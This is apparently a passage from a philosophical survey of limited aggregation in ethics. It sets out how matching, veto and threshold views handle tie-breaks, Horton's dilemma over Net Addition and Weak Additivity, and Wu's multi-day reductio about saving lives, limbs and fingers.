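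### Can a sore throat break a tie?

Tomlin's main worry about matching is that whether we should save a life, or hundreds of thousands of lives, could depend on whether one person has a mild headache. The headache is too weak to count against a death, but once the deaths on each side have been matched with each other, it may be the only claim left. Tomlin thinks this conflicts with the belief, common among people who favour limited aggregation, that "when people are dying, these tiny claims just don't matter".

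The simplest example is Kamm's case, in which she refused to let a sore throat break a tie between two lives. Under Sequential Claims-Matching, we set the two deaths aside and then must save the side with the sore throat. But Anchor by Competition excludes the sore throat, so the two sides remain level.

Some defenders of limited aggregation, including Rüger, accept that the sore throat decides. Hart (2022), in *Tie-breaks and Two Types of Relevance*, notes that van Gils and Tomlin call this "the smallest caliber bullet". The case for biting it is reasonable. One person will die whichever side we choose, and we are not ranking a sore throat above a life. If all else is equal, it seems better to cure the sore throat as well. But a coin toss would have given the person on the other side a 50 per cent chance of survival, and now he has none. If we owe him that chance, letting the sore throat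 decide deprives him of something very valuable.

Most people may side with Kamm. In *Partial Aggregation*, Kneer and Viehoff ran three experiments with 383 participants in total and found that the judgment that trivial benefits should not break ties was just as robust as the pair of judgments that motivate limited aggregation. This makes it awkward to give up the judgment about ties for a theory whose main attraction is that it fits what people think about headaches and paralysis, though the finding doesn't show that the judgment is correct.

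Van Gils and Tomlin consider an amendment that would keep Kamm's verdict. After the first round, a claim could become the new anchor only if it is relevant to the weakest of the claims already matched. A sore throat isn't relevant to a death, so it couldn't break a tie between two deaths. Hart objects that the amendment excludes too much. Suppose losing a hand isn't relevant to death either, so no number of lost hands would outweigh a life. If one person is dying on each side, and a hundred others on one side are about to lose a hand, the amendment requires a coin toss. Hart thinks we should save the side with the hundred, and that it would be disrespectful to ignore them.

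Tadros suggests that a defender of local relevance could instead say that a sore throat cannot justify denying a dying person an equal chance of rescue, even if it can offset weaker considerations. Hart replies that this creates a problem for cases involving lost hands. If lost hands can justify denying someone that chance, it seems that they should also be able to outweigh a death directly, but if they can't, the hundred hands do not break the tie.

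Hart's own solution uses two standards of relevance. A strict standard determines whether a claim can match or outweigh another claim. A more generous one, always measured from the strongest claim at stake, determines whether a claim can decide the choice once all stronger claims have been matched. In Hart's example, the strict standard reaches two levels and the generous one reaches four. Death is at Level 1, a lost hand is at Level 4 and a sore throat is at Level 100. A death therefore outweighs a hundred lost hands. The hundred hands can still decide between two deaths, but the sore throat cannot.

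Without other support, the second standard would seem designed just to produce these verdicts. Hart argues that when another dying person's claim to be saved matches a dying person's own, he still has a claim to an equal chance of being saved. This claim is weaker, so it is easier to outweigh. A hundred lost hands are serious enough to justify denying him an equal chance, but a sore throat is not. The explanation is plausible, and it locates the disagreement correctly, since the dying person loses a chance of being saved in the sore throat case. But it is still hard to say why the line should fall four levels down, and very small claims can affect people's chances indirectly. On Hart's view, a claim too weak to break a tie can sometimes offset one that would have broken it, which returns us to a coin toss.

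### Mann's defence of the simpler view

Mann keeps Anchor by Competition in replying to Tomlin, and distinguishes strong and weak versions of a dominance principle, much as in the discussion of Equal Consideration. Mann thinks a similar response answers Joe Horton's separate argument against limited aggregation, which uses something like the strong version.

Mann also rejects Tomlin's claim that the Relevance View gives no guidance about healthcare budgets, and argues that its principles extend to such cases. In a doctoral thesis, Mann adds that defenders of the view must accept a "binary contrastive" account of reasons to give plausible guidance when there are more than two options. On this account, a claim supports one option over another, and may be relevant in one comparison but irrelevant in the next. This is similar to local relevance, except that the comparisons are between whole options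 rather than between claims within two groups.

The idea suits Case 12 because a budget offers many options. Suppose that the trust has already treated 20 severe impairments and is deciding how to spend the other $500,000. It could treat 5,000 mild impairments, treat the other 20 severe impairments, or save the dying person. If we compare these options in pairs, we get the cycle from Case 6 again, so the trust cannot decide by pairwise comparisons alone.

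## Replies that use a veto, and Horton's further dilemma

Sequential Claims-Matching picks the same winner at both stages of Tomlin's cases, but Joe Horton's *Always Aggregate* (2018) extends Tomlin's attack to such views. Horton argues that every form of limited aggregation faces a dilemma, which Hart restates with simpler examples in *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma* (2024). Death, paraplegia, a lost limb and a lost finger form four levels, to which we can assign weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1. As in the earlier example, a claim is relevant to claims up to two levels above it, so enough lost limbs can outweigh a death but no number of lost fingers can.

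At Stage 1, Group A is one dying person and Group B is 1,000 people who will each lose a finger. You should save A. At Stage 2, 100 people who will each lose a limb join A, and five such people join B. Sequential Claims-Matching implies that you should now save B, even though these additions seem only to strengthen the case for A. It first matches the death against four of the five lost limbs in B, then matches the fifth against one of the lost limbs in A. This leaves 99 lost limbs in A, with a total weight of 198. The 1,000 lost fingers are relevant to these and outweigh them. The result is the same if the 100 people who join A face paraplegia instead.

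Van Gils and Tomlin had already stated a principle that rules out the original switch. Under their Principle of Net Addition, adding equally strong claims to both groups cannot make the group that gains more of them less worthy of choice compared with the other.

A view that avoids the switch faces the other half of the dilemma. When the version with paraplegia is split into two separate choices, five lost limbs outweigh one death by 10 to 8, and 1,000 lost fingers outweigh 100 paraplegias by 1,000 to 400. But if the only options are to save both winning groups or both losing groups, a view that avoids the switch must save the losing groups. This violates Weak Additivity, the principle that if A beats B and C beats D, then A with C beats B with D.

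### Rüger's veto

Rüger, in *Aggregation with Constraints* (2020), accepts the switch. Rüger's rule is to bring about the best outcome unless one person has much more at stake than anyone on the other side, which in effect gives that person a veto. Nobody has a veto in Case 5 or Case 7, so the rule avoids Tomlin's results there.

Its drawback appears when people with middling claims join both groups. Suppose Group A is one dying person and Group B is 1,000 people facing mild impairment. The dying person has a veto, so you should save A. Now add one person facing severe impairment to each group. The veto lapses, and on the weights used for Tomlin's cases (9.95 for a death, 1 for a severe impairment and 0.11 for a mild one), B wins by 111 to 10.95. If 90 people facing severe impairment joined A instead, and only one joined B, B would still win, by 111 to 99.95.

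Rüger denies that this gives equal claims unequal weight. If B contained only 85 mild impairments, its total with the severe impairment would be 10.35. That would outweigh the death alone, but not the death together with the severe impairment in A, so the claim added to A can make a difference. Rüger also argues that the veto lapses for a good reason, since the dying person had it because nobody on the other side had nearly as much at stake, and now somebody does. We should expect that relevant claims can change how we decide, whereas in Case 5 Anchor by Competition lets an irrelevant claim do so.

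Still, the severe impairment in B has only about a tenth of the weight of the death. It removes the veto, but the 1,000 mild impairments supply nearly all the weight needed to outweigh the death. Rüger considers a starker example, in which you can save two people from death, or save one person from death and cure some number of sore throats. Nobody has a veto, so with enough sore throats you should let the two die. Rüger concedes that this is a stronger challenge than Kamm's tie and gives the same defence, but limited aggregation was supposed to rule out letting an extra person die to cure sore throats.

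### Does limited aggregation have to reject separability?

Rüger's more general defence concerns separability, the idea that whatever is the same on both sides should not affect a choice. In the version that applies here, if we are indifferent between a part of one option and a part of the other, we should compare only the rest. Adding one severe impairment to each side should therefore make no difference, but under Rüger's rule it can change the choice.

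Separability also supports Weak Additivity. Suppose that A beats B and C beats D. By separability, A with C beats B with C, because C is on both sides. Likewise, B with C beats B with D, because B is on both sides. If "ought to be chosen over" is transitive here, A with C beats B with D.

Rüger concludes that Horton has restated a central feature of limited aggregation more than found a fault in it. On such views, what we should do depends on how much one person has at stake compared with others. Egalitarians reject separability for a similar reason, since they care how well people fare relative to one another.

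This makes some violation of separability unsurprising, but it doesn't excuse every violation. Net Addition is a much narrower principle, and Hart points out that we can keep it while rejecting Weak Additivity. Someone who thinks that claims affect one another's relevance has no obvious reason to think that a group can lose by gaining more than its rival.

### Steuwer's veto

Steuwer combines matching with a more limited veto in a view called Hybrid Balance Relevant Claims. You balance claims against each other from the strongest down, and a claim can balance another only if the two are relevant to each other. Anyone with a strong claim can also veto counting claims that are irrelevant to their own, if counting them would mean that this person is not saved. Both conditions rest on the idea that we owe a respectful justification to everyone we fail to save. For example, we can respectfully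 tell a dying person that we are saving many people from paraplegia, but not that we are preventing headaches.

Steuwer's severe, moderate and mild claims correspond here to death, severe impairment and mild impairment. Ten claims of one kind exactly balance one of the next kind up, so Stage 1 of Case 5 is a tie. At Stage 2, the billion mild impairments would decide the case against the dying person, so she vetoes counting mild impairments on either side, and the tie remains. In Case 7, the mild impairments are in the dying person's own group. Steuwer calls them her "allies", and she has no reason to veto them, so A still wins. The view therefore satisfies both of Tomlin's principles in these cases.

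The veto also blocks a simple version of Horton's switch, in which 11 severe impairments are added to each side of a choice between one death and 1,000 mild impairments. With matching alone, the mild impairments would determine the choice, but the dying person can veto them. In Kamm's case, the veto stops a sore throat from breaking the tie between two deaths.

But adding the same claim to both groups can still change which group wins. In Steuwer's Case Two, Group A is one dying person and 11 people facing mild impairment, while Group B is 11 people facing severe impairment. The death balances ten of the severe impairments, the mild impairments outweigh the eleventh, and A wins. Case Two* adds one dying person to each group. The dying person in B can veto the mild impairments, and without them B wins by 21 to 20, counting each severe impairment as 1 and each death as 10.

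Steuwer accepts this verdict because saving A would now mean leaving someone in B to die in order to help people with mild impairments. That is a real difference between the two cases, but the result doesn't depend on the original choice being close. With 1,000 mild impairments in A, Group A would win the original choice by 110 to 11 and would still lose once a dying person was added to each group.

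Hart argues that Steuwer's view also violates Net Addition. On the scale where a death weighs 8, suppose ten people in A will each lose a limb, and 100 people in B have claims that weigh 0.5 each. These weak claims are relevant to lost limbs but not to paraplegia. B wins by 50 to 20. Now one person facing paraplegia joins A and two others facing it join B. The person facing paraplegia in A can veto the weak claims, so A wins by 24 to 8, and one person is saved from paraplegia at the expense of two others.

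Hart's other example has a worse result. If two people facing paraplegia join A and two dying people join B, the veto again removes the weak claims, and A wins by 28 to 16. B loses because of the people added to A, even though those added to B face a more serious harm. Hart also thinks it is unfair to people with weak claims that their claims count only when they help the person with the strongest claim.

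### Matching the closest claims first

Hart's own solution, a rule called Match by Closeness, changes the order of matching. We match each claim, where possible, with the relevant claims closest to it in strength. In Horton's case, the five lost limbs in B now match five of the lost limbs in A. The death remains unmatched, and since the lost fingers cannot count against it, you should still save A. If the 100 people who joined A face paraplegia instead, the lost limbs match some of their claims, and you should still save A.

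Hart argues that the rule can never violate Net Addition. When equally strong claims join both groups, the rule matches the smaller set in full without matching any of it against the strongest claim on the other side. Adding these claims therefore cannot make previously irrelevant claims relevant. The rule also settles the earlier example in which the order of matching decided whom to save. It favours Group B.

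The reason for preferring close matches is again respect. It is better to tell someone facing paraplegia that we are saving others from paraplegia than that we are saving fingers. Hart presents the rule as an extension of Kamm's view that we should set equal and opposing claims against each other and decide by the claims left unbalanced.

Match by Closeness still violates Weak Additivity, but Hart argues that no limited view can avoid this. The same four groups can be paired in two ways:

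| Choice | Weights | You should save |
|---|---|---|
| A (1 death) or B (5 lost limbs) | 8 to 10 | B |
| C (100 paraplegias) or D (1,000 lost fingers) | 400 to 1,000 | D |
| A (1 death) or D (1,000 lost fingers) | 8 to 0, as lost fingers are irrelevant | A |
| C (100 paraplegias) or B (5 lost limbs) | 400 to 10 | C |

By Weak Additivity, the first two rows imply that B with D beats A with C, and the last two imply the reverse. Steuwer had found the same conflict with different numbers. If Hart is right, Horton's argument isn't a dilemma, because every limited view has to give up Weak Additivity and there is no benefit in giving up Net Addition as well.

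### A fixed threshold

The proof applies only to views that accept all four verdicts in the table. Liao and Lim (2024), in *Lives, Limbs, and Liver Spots*, defend a form of limited aggregation that doesn't. They draw a fixed line instead of comparing claims with each other. Claims above the line are all relevant to one another and can be added up, while claims below it never count against those above. They place the line using Liao's theory of what human beings need to pursue the basic activities that make up a good life. Death, paralysis and the loss of a finger fall above the line, and liver spots, grazes and hangovers fall below it.

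On this view, enough lost fingers can outweigh a death, so the third verdict in the table fails. If lost fingers were below the line, the second would fail instead, because 100 paraplegias would outweigh any number of lost fingers. Rejecting either verdict removes the contradiction. The view satisfies separability and transitivity because adding people to a case never changes whether anyone else's claim is relevant.

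Liao and Lim's preferred version has two drawbacks. It never requires us to satisfy claims below the line, even when doing so requires no sacrifice, and it permits us to prevent five people from getting liver spots when we could have prevented ten. They prefer it because the alternatives either let liver spots break a tie between two lives or violate separability.

The line also leads to two verdicts that are hard to accept. If a one-inch cut falls just above it and a 0.9-inch cut just below, we should prevent a single one-inch cut rather than any number of 0.9-inch cuts, and enough one-inch cuts would outweigh a death. Liao and Lim reply that a cut above the line must affect how the body functions, so the two cuts differ in kind, or that the line is fuzzy. Their reply makes the first verdict easier to accept, but many people drawn to limited aggregation would not let someone die to prevent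 one-inch cuts. The comparative views can avoid the second verdict because they don't require everything relevant to a lost limb to be relevant to a death.

### Is Weak Additivity worth keeping?

Hart argues that giving up Weak Additivity is bearable for the comparative views, since the principle often fails in ordinary life. A bookend is worth more with its pair, and a football team can win even if each of its players is worse than the opponent in the same position. These examples show only that the principle fails when the parts interact. Hart thinks claims interact too, because combining the groups changes what each claim competes with. Before the groups are combined, the five lost limbs can be matched only with the death. Once the paraplegias are on the same side as the death, the limbs can be matched more closely with them, which leaves the death unmatched.

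Hart appeals to dominance to explain why we should still keep Net Addition. When we add 100 lost limbs to one side and five to the other, the larger set is better in one respect and worse in none, so nothing could justify a switch to the side with the smaller set. When we add 100 paraplegias to one side and 1,000 lost fingers to the other, the paraplegias are stronger claims but the lost fingers are more numerous. Whether the greater number matters can then depend on who else is involved.

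Rüger's derivation shows that Hart's view violates transitivity. Under Match by Closeness, identical claims on both sides match each other first, so both steps that use separability hold in Hart's example. B with C beats A with C, and B with D beats B with C, but A with C beats B with D. Defenders who have already accepted cycles like the one in Case 6 therefore don't have to accept a new kind of drawback.

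### The arm-span example

Horton gives an example meant to show that this consequence is unacceptable. There are buttons for A and B on your left and for C and D on your right, and you may press one in each pair. If your arms are slightly too short to reach both pairs at once, you face two separate choices, and you should press B and then D. If your arms were slightly longer, you could permissibly press A and C together. It seems absurd that whom you save should depend on your arm span.

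Hart replies that whether to treat the choices as one depends on whether one restricts the other, not on your arm span. With Horton's buttons, pressing B leaves you free to press C, so you should treat the choices separately and press B and D. To reproduce the combined case, the buttons would have to be wired so that pressing B rules out C and pressing D rules out A. Then you should treat them as one choice and save A with C.

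This answers the example as Horton gives it, but it makes whom you save depend on how the buttons are wired. With free buttons, you could also save A with D, or B with C. Having those options changes the right choice from A with C to B with D, even though you take neither of them. In Case 6, an option you don't take also affects your choice, but that option adds a dying person whom you might disrespect, whereas here the same people need help in both versions.

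### Choices on different days

The problem gets worse when the choices really are separate. Horton (2020), in *Aggregation, Risk, and Reductio*, uses risk to argue that no view of this kind can be adequate. Wu, in *Aggregation and Reductio* (2021), restates the argument with a long corridor of buttons. Each button cures one person's headache and gives someone else a ticket in an enormous lottery whose winner will be killed. Pressing any one button seems fine, since we accept similar risks when we drive to fetch someone an aspirin. But pressing them all cures a vast number of headaches and kills one person, which limited aggregation forbids.

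Wu then shows that the argument doesn't need risk. Suppose that 20 arms outweigh a life, 20 fingers outweigh an arm, and no number of fingers outweighs a life. You know that you will face these three choices:

| Day | Options | You should save |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 2 lives or 40 arms | 40 arms |
| Tuesday | 80 arms or 1,600 fingers | 1,600 fingers |
| Wednesday | 3,200 fingers or 1 life | 1 life |

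If you follow the verdict each day, you save one life, 40 arms and 1,600 fingers, while the people you turn away lose twice as many of each. None of these choices restricts another, so Hart's reply about the buttons seems to require treating them separately. Hart relied on dominance to explain why Net Addition must hold, but here treating the choices separately leads to a dominated result.

Wu replies that the objection mixes two ways of thinking about choices over time. We can judge each choice by the reasons that bear on it, which supports the daily verdicts, or we can choose the best overall plan, which supports saving the larger numbers. A contradiction arises only if both must guide the same choice, and Wu argues that they give different verdicts in other areas too. Suppose you have no preference between tea and coffee, and adding a dollar to either doesn't change that. On Monday you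 may choose tea over coffee plus a dollar, and on Tuesday coffee over tea plus a dollar. You end up with one tea and one coffee, when you could have had the same drinks and two dollars.

Horton objects to both approaches. If we judge each choice separately, we have to save the smaller numbers over three days, although we would have to save the larger numbers if we could do it all on Monday. If we follow a plan, what we should do on Monday may depend on whether we expect to live until Wednesday. Wu notes that the objection to each approach gets its force from the other, so a defender can choose one approach and resist the objection to it. The tea drinker loses only two dollars, though, while a defender who judges each day separately has to accept a second death, 40 more lost arms and 1,600 more lost fingers.
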